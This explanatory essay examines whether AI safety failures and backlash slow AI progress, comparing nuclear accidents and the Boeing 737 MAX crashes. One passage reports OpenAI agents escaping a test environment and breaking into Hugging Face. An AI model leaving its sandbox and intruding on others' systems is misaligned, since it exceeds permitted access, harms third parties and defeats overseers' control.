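# Safety failures and public backlash as brakes on AI progress

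## The argument that safety failures slow AI more than safety work does

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to improve them. They also spend money, computing power and staff time on safety work, which includes research, testing, security and monitoring to prevent harm from AI systems. People often see this work as competing with AI development, since computing power used to monitor one model is not available to train the next. A company or country in a hurry therefore seems to have a reason to limit safety work.

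The contrary argument, in its simplest form, is that safety work takes time now but prevents failures that would delay AI for longer. A safety failure is an accident, a misuse or a loss of control that safety work should have prevented. Serious failures can set off a backlash, a hostile reaction by the public, customers, courts or politicians that makes it harder to continue. People may sue, customers may leave, or a government may order a moratorium, which is a halt to an activity for a set time or until the industry meets certain conditions.

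The argument is about delays to capability progress, meaning how quickly the best AI systems become able to do more. This can differ from how quickly companies release AI systems or customers adopt them. A company may hold a finished frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) for months before releasing it, and a hospital that abandons a chatbot has little effect on what a laboratory can build.

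The burden of safety work is easier to measure than its benefit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The argument that safety work saves time overall assumes that it prevents failures and that those failures would have caused longer delays than the work itself.

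Some evidence supports the assumption about prevention. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had the protection but had not applied it where the failure happened. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but it describes the kind of case that most favours the argument, in which a small precaution would have prevented a serious failure.

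### From a failure to slower progress

A safety failure slows a developer's progress only if four things happen. The failure draws public attention. That attention leads someone with power over the developer (a regulator, a court, an insurer, customers, investors or its own staff) to respond. The response takes away something the developer needs, such as permission to operate, capital, computing power, sites for data centres or skilled people. The developer's models then improve more slowly as a result. Even if each step is likely, all four may be unlikely to happen together. If each had a 70% chance, independently of the others, only about one failure in four would slow progress. Nobody knows the real odds, and a very large disaster would raise all of them at once.

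Public attention has the most effect when there is someone to blame. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on a web forum, contrasts the weak political response to the COVID-19 pandemic with the strong response to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. It attributes the difference to the public being able to hold the nuclear industry responsible. A reader replied with a hypothetical case in which a nuclear warhead goes off in a city and the cause is unclear. Some experts suspect that an AI hacked the controls, others suspect terrorists or an accident, and by the time the evidence against the AI is fairly convincing, the disaster is no longer in the news. Another reader expected strong regulation after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely.

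A safety failure can also draw attention without slowing AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face break-in as one reason for the industry to slow down. His main rivals agreed, but President Trump did not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reported that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and quoted the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. AI workers had already responded in July, when 1,224 of them, by Semafor's count, signed a petition for regulation to "pace the frontier". The petition asked Washington to support an international effort that might slow companies down later but, as Fortune (2026) noted, it did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

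Even when a safety failure leads to real restrictions, they may target the wrong things. One participant in the forum discussion thought an AI accident might lead to the general public being barred from buying powerful chips while the laboratories carried on. Another expected Congress to regulate by criteria that make sense to Congress, and perhaps to outlaw useful safety methods by mistake. But a backlash can also deprive AI research of inputs without any law. If AI research became shameful to the public, graduates would choose other fields, investors would worry about their own reputations, and suppliers of chips, offices or legal services might withdraw. This would require lasting hostility, far stronger than ordinary unease about a new technology.

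Estimates of what drives AI progress help show how much losing one input would matter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, breaks the growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) into three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the study rounds down to ten.

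If a backlash frightened investors so badly that spending on hardware stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. That is about 2.2 doublings a year instead of 3.5, which is a real slowdown but far from a stop. This calculation is generous to the developers, since it assumes that the researchers who find better algorithms keep their jobs and have enough computing power to test their ideas. It also leaves out the possibility that work moves abroad or into secrecy, which several of the forum's readers expected.

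### Later releases, later training runs and lasting cuts

The word "slowdown" covers events with very different effects on capability progress. OpenAI's announcements of August 2026 show two of them side by side.

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would do more testing and security work before releasing Astra, a model then in development, and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. Delaying a release alone keeps a model from the public, but the company still has whatever capabilities the model has already gained. The delay may indirectly slow progress somewhat, because sales help pay for training.

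OpenAI also announced a training pause, a developer's own temporary halt to training some or all of its models. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, but continued with smaller runs. A pause of this kind delays later models by at most its own length, and usually by less, because other work continues in the meantime.

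A lasting cut in inputs lowers the rate of progress, so the delay it causes keeps growing. A cut that slows progress by a tenth adds about five weeks of delay every year, so in less than five months it causes more delay than a single two-week pause. People who compare AI with nuclear power after Three Mile Island are thinking of a lasting cut, but nothing OpenAI announced in August was one.

"Pacing", the word that AI executives took up in the summer of 2026, counts as a delay. In a September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it.

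### One company or the whole industry

A slowdown is firm-specific if it affects only the company that failed, while its rivals continue or even gain, and industry-wide if it also affects companies that did not fail. The August pauses look firm-specific. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced them days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

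A safety failure can ruin a company yet barely slow capability progress, because whichever company is ahead sets the frontier. Suppose the leading company stops and the runner-up, three months behind, keeps going at its usual speed. After three months the runner-up reaches the leader's level, and the best available model then improves as fast as before. The frontier therefore loses at most three months, however long the leader's halt lasts.

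That calculation assumes the runner-up's speed is fixed, which may be wrong. Economists call the effect of one company's failure on its rivals a spillover. Rivals may gain the failed company's customers and staff, or they may face the same new rules and nervous investors. They may also slow down because they have less competition. The argument holds for AI as a whole only if the spillovers that slow rivals outweigh those that help them. Developers seem to doubt that a lone halt achieves much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among them that progress might soon require a slowdown, and that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

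### Deciding what caused a slowdown

A slowdown that follows a safety failure may have another cause. To show that the failure caused it, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the failure. Event studies, a standard method for share prices, compare a share's actual return with the return investors could have expected without the event. There is no equally neat method for capability progress.

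It is hard to tell how much of Astra's delay was due to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave two reasons for its caution in August: the break-in and, separately, early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, already required stronger safeguards for a model that dangerous, so at least some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. The break-in more clearly caused the halt that OpenAI ordered immediately afterward. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each type of work one by one.

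OpenAI said the security work that followed the break-in brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Advocates of the argument can attribute those delays to the failure, and sceptics can attribute them to safety work. Both are partly right, because OpenAI would have needed stronger isolation for its most capable models sooner or later, and the break-in caused only the haste and the stoppage of other work.

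Backlash can also arise without a safety failure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei interprets public hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, better safety work would do little to reduce that hostility.

### Who makes the argument, and who wants the slowdown

The clearest statement of this argument comes from people who want AI to advance. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, a March 2025 Just Security commentary that the Washington think tank CNAS also carries in part, warns that one large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust, bring in heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. It concludes that for AI, "breaking things is the surest way to put the brakes on progress." It proposes light remedies, such as government testing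 of advanced models and a central system for reporting incidents. Its case rests almost wholly on the analogy with nuclear power, and it does not explain why a single failure would stop the whole AI industry rather than just the company responsible.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, uses the Hindenburg airship disaster as his analogy. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. But aeroplanes could take over the airships' passengers, and it is hard to name a technology that could replace AI in the same way.

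Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They list "deliberate slowdown" as one of seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superhuman AI, with accidents and societal backlash among its causes. They think large accidents or credible near misses could make further growth in AI systems politically, legally or commercially impossible, even if it remained technically achievable. But they add that economic and military competition might override these pressures, since states that adopt powerful technologies tend to outlast those that refuse them. They assign no probability to either outcome and leave the size of the effect open.

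AI developers have come close to making this argument. Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others, has said that the world will get the benefits of AI only if the need to "make the risks manageable" is taken seriously, and that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (Briefly, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* likewise credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers. These are claims about sales, which can pay for more training, but they are not claims that safety work makes models improve faster.

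Dario Amodei has said something closer to the opposite. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he described the commercial pressure on Anthropic and said that "all this safety stuff we do" makes it harder to bear. By September he was asking for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that no laboratory had solved the relevant safety problems well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported. Both men consider safety worth the loss of speed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sees no need for the whole industry to slow down. He believes market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe, according to a Fortune headline from 16 September.

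Some people who expect a backlash would welcome one. The forum essay's author thinks a disaster that killed millions would come close to shutting AI research down if the public could pin it on a large technology company, and sympathises with those who hope for a survivable disaster as a second chance. Writers on AI risk call such a disaster a warning shot, meaning a harmful but limited event that persuades people of a larger danger while they can still act. On this argument, safety work that prevents warning shots would also keep capability progress going, which is awkward for anyone who wants slower AI. A participant in the same discussion, who thought a warning shot was as likely to speed AI up as to slow it down, strongly advised against trying to cause one.

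## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

People who expect an accident to stop AI usually have nuclear power in mind. Trevor Klee gives a simple version of the argument in an essay for a prize competition on AI forecasts. In his account, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, huge crowds marched against nuclear power, and the United States authorised no new reactors until 2012. Klee expected a mishap with a moderately capable AI system to delay human-level AI by decades in the same way. The accident and the long gap in building both happened, but the gap also had other causes, and energy researchers still disagree about how much of it the accident explains.

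### The accident and its immediate costs

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor held too much water when it held too little, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The thick building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material, though some gas escaped.

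Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident, and Klee notes that no clear rise in radiation sickness or cancer followed in the area. Some residents left their homes, but 98% of them returned within three weeks. The accident still came at a bad time for the industry, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant on the verge of meltdown, had opened 12 days earlier, according to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*. By Klee's figures, 65,000 people attended a rally against nuclear power in Washington that May, and 200,000 protested in New York in September.

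According to *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, cut its dividend and told shareholders on 9 May that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs. Physics Today reported that the company's other reactor on the site, which was undamaged, did not restart until 1985.

Other companies suffered as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made the owners of similar reactors shut them down until they had changed equipment and procedures. It also stopped issuing operating licences for newly finished plants. This pause lasted 11 months if one counts the limited licence granted in February 1980, or 17 months if one counts only full-power licences, the first of which came that August. Meanwhile the NRC drew up a long list of required changes, including better instruments,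 redesigned control rooms, retraining for operators and plans to evacuate the surrounding area.

The stricter rules remained after the pause ended. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated the accident as a natural experiment, a sudden outside change that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. They described a permanent increase in the intensity of safety regulation and a greater likelihood that state regulators would refuse utilities' requests to recover operating costs from their customers.

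Investors marked down the whole industry after the Three Mile Island accident. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) is the main event study of its effect on electric utilities' shares. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) examined utilities' borrowing costs and described the effect on share returns throughout the industry as dramatic. Event studies found larger falls for utilities that had more nuclear capacity, were already in trouble with the NRC, or had reactors near large cities. A follow-up paper, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, questioned Bowen and colleagues' method of adding up each share's unexpected returns over time. The pattern is still consistent with investors expecting the accident to make every reactor more expensive, so that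 companies with more reactors would lose more.

So the accident hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. In the terms used for AI, it caused an industry-wide slowdown in licensing and a harmful spillover in the stock market. Whether it ended reactor construction is harder to determine.

### Orders had collapsed five years earlier

In 1974 the United States had 54 operating reactors and another 197 on order, and its government expected nuclear power to supply half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. Utilities had ordered roughly 40 reactors in 1973, but they ordered four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978. They ordered none in 1979 or for decades afterwards.

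*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a blog post by the energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, combined their database of reactors with NRC records of cancellations. Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973, and about 40% of the cancellations came before the accident. Hultman and Koomey repeated that figure in *Three Mile Island* (2013), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where they argued that the industry already faced serious economic obstacles when the accident happened.

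This means the accident might have caused at most 60% of cancellations, because the problems that led to the earlier ones had not gone away. The largest was probably slower growth in demand. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to about 3%. A utility that had planned for demand to double in a decade now needed to plan for an increase of only a third, and a reactor could take most of that decade to build.

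Utilities went on building for demand that did not come. They normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need to meet the year's peak demand. Koomey found that this reserve rose to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41% through 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order another power station of any kind, whether or not the public fears nuclear power.

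Borrowing also became far more expensive. American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. Utilities borrow heavily to build a plant and earn nothing from it until it opens. At 15% interest, a debt doubles in five years, so a utility whose plant opens five years late can owe twice as much on its early spending.

The industry also caused some of its own troubles. Utilities rushed into larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and began building many plants with as little as 10% of the design complete. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examined seven countries and found that costs went from falling to rising in the late 1960s and the 1970s. *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, a well-known history of the industry that Koomey cites, came out in 1978, the year before the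 Three Mile Island accident.

A 1978 law then opened the market to independent power producers. According to Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey quotes, the risk of overruns and cancellations shifted from utilities' customers to investors, who did not want it. This helps explain why orders did not return later in the 1980s, once the excess capacity had begun to shrink.

Reactor orders had dried up before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident could not have stopped them. It may have prevented a recovery, but a recovery before the late 1980s would have required utilities to order reactors they did not need, with money they could hardly afford to borrow.

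### The reactors caught half-built

Nuclear advocates have a better case when they turn to the plants under construction in March 1979. These made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. In it, Ted Nordhaus, who favours more nuclear power, argues that the country stopped building because the costs of these plants rose so sharply.

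Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that by the late 1970s reactors of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months, and several took more than 250. The slowest was Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which began operating in 2016, 43 years after work on it started, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Its owner had stopped construction for more than twenty of those years.

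In Koomey's data, the fastest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years to build. The shortest construction time rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 could explain this pattern, because plants begun in 1973 and 1974 would have been far enough along for refits to be expensive, while builders could still change the designs of later ones. Hultman and Koomey call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, since the same plants also faced high interest rates and falling demand.

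Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, assembled the widest set of cost figures, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. They measured overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. Their Breakthrough Institute summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that costs and construction times rose sharply for American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Other countries had much milder increases, and South Korea's costs fell steadily. They conclude that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

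They also note that builders finished St. Lucie 2 in Florida in six years at a competitive price, even though it, like the others, was under construction at the time of the accident. The new rules did not doom every project, and the builder's skill seems to have mattered a great deal.

Costs were also climbing steeply before the accident. A post in an online forum thread, *AHC*, gives figures, apparently from the same paper, for 48 reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before March 1979. Their overnight cost nearly tripled, from $600–$900 per kilowatt of capacity to $1,800–$2,500. Pielke reads the paper as showing a peak of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt for plants completed later. The increase after the accident was larger, but it continued an existing trend.

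Two groups criticized the paper in the journal that published it. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out the interest that makes slow projects so expensive. They said the South Korean figures were unaudited and came from the country's nuclear utility. They also found that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, pointed out that by the original paper's own figures, interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% had gone over budget.

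These objections seriously weaken the claim that nuclear power need not become more expensive, but they weaken the claim about Three Mile Island less. If the accident delayed plants, it also added to their interest bills, so a measure that ignores interest understates the harm. Koomey and colleagues accept this and agree that the accident raised costs. They deny only that it was the main reason for the industry's decline. The two sides are much closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. They mostly disagree about what would have happened to new orders without the accident, and neither has data on that.

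The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how the causes combined. In November 1980, a research institute for utility regulators projected that Shoreham would cost at least five times its first estimate (NRRI, 1980). Three Mile Island had happened only 20 months earlier, so the new rules can explain only part of the overrun. The owner finished the plant, but it never went into commercial operation because county officials refused to take part in the evacuation planning that the NRC had begun to require after the accident. In 1989 the owner agreed to give it up. Without the accident, Shoreham would probably have opened, though late and far over budget.

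### Where the money went

Total costs do not show how much of the rise came from safety rules. To estimate that share, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the totals in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first calculated the learning rate for 107 American plants, which is the percentage by which costs fall each time the total amount built doubles. Most technologies have a positive rate because builders improve with practice. The rate for American nuclear power was minus 115%, so costs multiplied by about 2.15 with each doubling.

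Mixing different designs together might have produced this result, so they separately checked the four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Next they tracked the cost of one common Westinghouse reactor design from 1976 to 1987, using government estimates that divide the cost into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, made up 72% of the cost increase. The estimators blamed several causes, including the many new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, work that crews had to redo, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

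The productivity figures are the strongest evidence that the accident had an effect. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured productivity as the volume of steel and concrete installed per hour worked. Productivity on nuclear sites dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980, and over the whole period it fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally. But surveys of workers also pointed to ordinary bad management. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and more than a quarter of the lost time came from missing tools and materials.

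Finally, they modelled the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with site work, and roughly another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. Most of the rest came from declining performance that no rule had directly required. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. The containment building is also only a small part of the plant's cost, and 80% of the increase came after 1987. The 30% is therefore a rough indication of how much direct safety interference can contribute to rising construction costs, rather than a measure of Three Mile Island's effect.

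The accident may also have made nuclear technology harder to improve. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in a draft paper that it stifled innovation in nuclear physics as well as halting the growth of the fleet. Klee similarly argues that investors had no reason to pay for a new type of reactor that nobody would be allowed to build. This effect is the closest nuclear parallel to slower capability progress in AI, but it has the weakest evidence. As with the claim that the accident halted the fleet's growth, the difficulty is that orders began to collapse in 1974, which would have discouraged inventors anyway. And since American reactors had become more expensive as the industry gained experience, another decade of building might not have improved them much.

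### Utilities begin to inspect each other

The companies that already owned reactors concluded from the accident that they might all lose their plants if a second meltdown happened anywhere in the country. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), following advice from the commission that President Carter had appointed to investigate. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. A utility with a spotless record could still lose its plants through another company's carelessness, as theories of shared reputation describe.

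Knowing this does not by itself make utilities careful, because each would benefit if the others spent money on safety while it saved its own. To counter this incentive, INPO sent teams, which included staff on loan from other utilities, to inspect and grade every plant regularly. It kept the grades from the public but presented them to the assembled chief executives, so that the head of a badly run company would be embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

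Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. Pressure from other utilities worked much better once a public regulator had shown it was willing to close a plant.

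American reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By the early 2000s they produced about 90%. For a fleet of about a hundred reactors, that improvement was equivalent to adding about fifty reactors that performed at the 1980 level.

How much of this INPO achieved is uncertain. The NRC's stricter rules applied to the same plants in the same years, and all utilities joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Part of the improvement came from competition. Makarin, Qian and Wang, whose work on Chernobyl is discussed next, cite research showing that deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s made nuclear plants more efficient, with no detectable loss of safety. Still, the record shows that stricter safety standards do not necessarily reduce output. Existing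 plants became safer and more productive at the same time, although new plants remained too expensive to order.

### Chernobyl and the countries that stopped

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 did far more harm than the accident at Three Mile Island. It had serious design flaws and no Western-style containment building, and its operators made grave mistakes. It released radioactive material for around nine days, and the clean-up required more than 500,000 people.

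*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985, growth fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year per country, depending on whether the calculation allowed for national income or for each country's own trend. In the other 19, it fell by about 0.3 reactors a year in two versions of the calculation and did not fall in the third.

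They attribute this to competitors exploiting the public's fear. They linked campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and the change was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to discuss other public safety issues.

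The lobbying evidence is more convincing than the reactor counts. Most reactors that opened in 1985 had been ordered more than a decade earlier. The US fleet grew in the early 1980s because of orders placed before 1974. Utilities cancelled every later order, so the fleet was bound to stop growing once those reactors were finished. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) concludes from the paper's graphs that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States, but the graphs can't support that conclusion because the drop would have happened at about the same time anyway.

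The abstract of an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, partly answers this by attributing the decline in democracies to longer construction delays. Delays can slow the opening of new reactors immediately, even if the reactors were ordered years earlier. But comparing the years before and after 1986 also captures the effects of everything else that changed then, including a collapse in oil prices that made rival fuels cheaper. Chernobyl probably accounts for some of the decline in democracies, but less than the calculation suggests.

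Politics changed more visibly in Europe than in America. Makarin and colleagues cite surveys in which positive views of nuclear energy in Finland fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl. Sweden's Green Party entered parliament in 1988. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that voters in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to support the party, after accounting for their earlier views on nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990.

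Some countries where Chernobyl had strengthened opposition to nuclear power later built new reactors. Belarus received about 70% of the fallout. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its government raised the idea of a nuclear plant in 1997, retreated after a public outcry, and then agreed to a moratorium until 2008 but soon abandoned it. Belarus has since opened a plant with Russian help. Finland, where opinion had turned sharply against nuclear power, also later built another reactor.

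Backlash also worked against safety. Makarin and colleagues found that countries that stopped building new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that old reactors have more accidents.

### Four countries after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Governments' responses to the same accident ranged from abandoning nuclear power to pausing approvals, which suggests that the responses depended heavily on conditions before the accident.

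**Germany** went furthest, though no German reactor had failed. Only months before the Fukushima accident, its government had extended the working lives of its 17 reactors against strong opposition. Within days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors taken off the grid. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022, though an energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the vote restored and hastened a policy that Merkel had tried to reverse. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the closures cost society between three and eight billion euros a year, mainly through air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power.

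Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. It did not formally abandon nuclear power, but reactors that closed for routine maintenance could not restart until they had passed new safety tests and, in practice, until local governments agreed. The country ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015, and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. Each reactor needed its own approval, and many owners decided that upgrading an old plant to meet the new standards was not worth the cost.

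After Fukushima, France inspected its reactors, required improvements such as extra emergency power supplies, and kept them running. Nuclear plants supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity, and it had little coal or gas of its own. Parliament voted in 2015 to reduce nuclear power's share to half, but successive governments postponed the target and then abandoned it. In 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for six new reactors.

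China stopped approving new plants five days after the Fukushima accident and inspected its existing ones. It let work continue on most reactors already under construction. In October 2012, after a pause of about 19 months, it began approving plants again, but only on the coast and with stricter safety requirements. With many reactors already under way, China saw a dip in new construction starts a little later but no lasting change of direction.

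Democracy explains only part of this variation. Germany, Japan and France all had elected governments and free newspapers, but France had kept building after Chernobyl, and its fleet grew from 43 reactors in 1985 to 58 by the end of the century. Unlike France, Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had already served in government, and plenty of coal. The earlier version of the Chernobyl study also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels. Accidents harmed nuclear power most where opponents were already organised and the country could get its electricity from other sources.

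A country that closes a nuclear reactor can burn more gas instead, and most customers will notice only the price. Nuclear power is therefore an uncertain guide to AI, which has no such obvious substitute.

### Reactor building in 2026

At the start of 2026, China was building about half of the reactors under construction worldwide, and its government had been approving around ten more each year. The 19-month pause after Fukushima is now hard to see in its reactor totals.

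At the start of the year, the United States had no large power reactor under construction. Two had opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024, and were meant to prove that American companies could build reactors again. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the original estimate at $14 billion, and the final bill exceeded $30 billion. Crews at Vogtle installed concrete at between an eighth and a thirteenth of the rate in industry guidelines. Three Mile Island, four decades earlier, can hardly explain these figures directly, but the long gap in construction had left the country short of people who knew how to do the work.

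Political support has nevertheless returned. In May 2025 President Trump set a target of ten large new reactors under construction by 2030, and companies that need electricity for data centres have begun signing contracts with nuclear plants, including one at Three Mile Island. The undamaged reactor there ran from 1985 until September 2019, when its owner closed it 15 years before its licence expired because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years, and the owner has been preparing to restart it in 2027.

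## Aviation after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Airlines need jet aircraft in a way that countries do not need nuclear power, but they can choose their supplier. The American company Boeing and its European rival Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. When two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, airlines could turn to Airbus, which sold a similar aircraft. The leading AI companies also have close rivals, so in this respect aviation is a better parallel for AI than nuclear power is.

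### A design that trusted one sensor

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a new Airbus jet that burned less fuel. Instead of designing a new aircraft, Boeing put larger engines on the 737, a model from the 1960s. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, explain that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that Boeing left the software out of the pilots' handbook. Boeing wanted pilots to need little retraining for the MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

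The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor had failed, and MCAS had pushed the nose down dozens of times while the pilots fought to raise it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

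Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also cites pressure to keep up production and a conflict of interest. The FAA had long let Boeing employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf, so these employees depended on Boeing for their careers.

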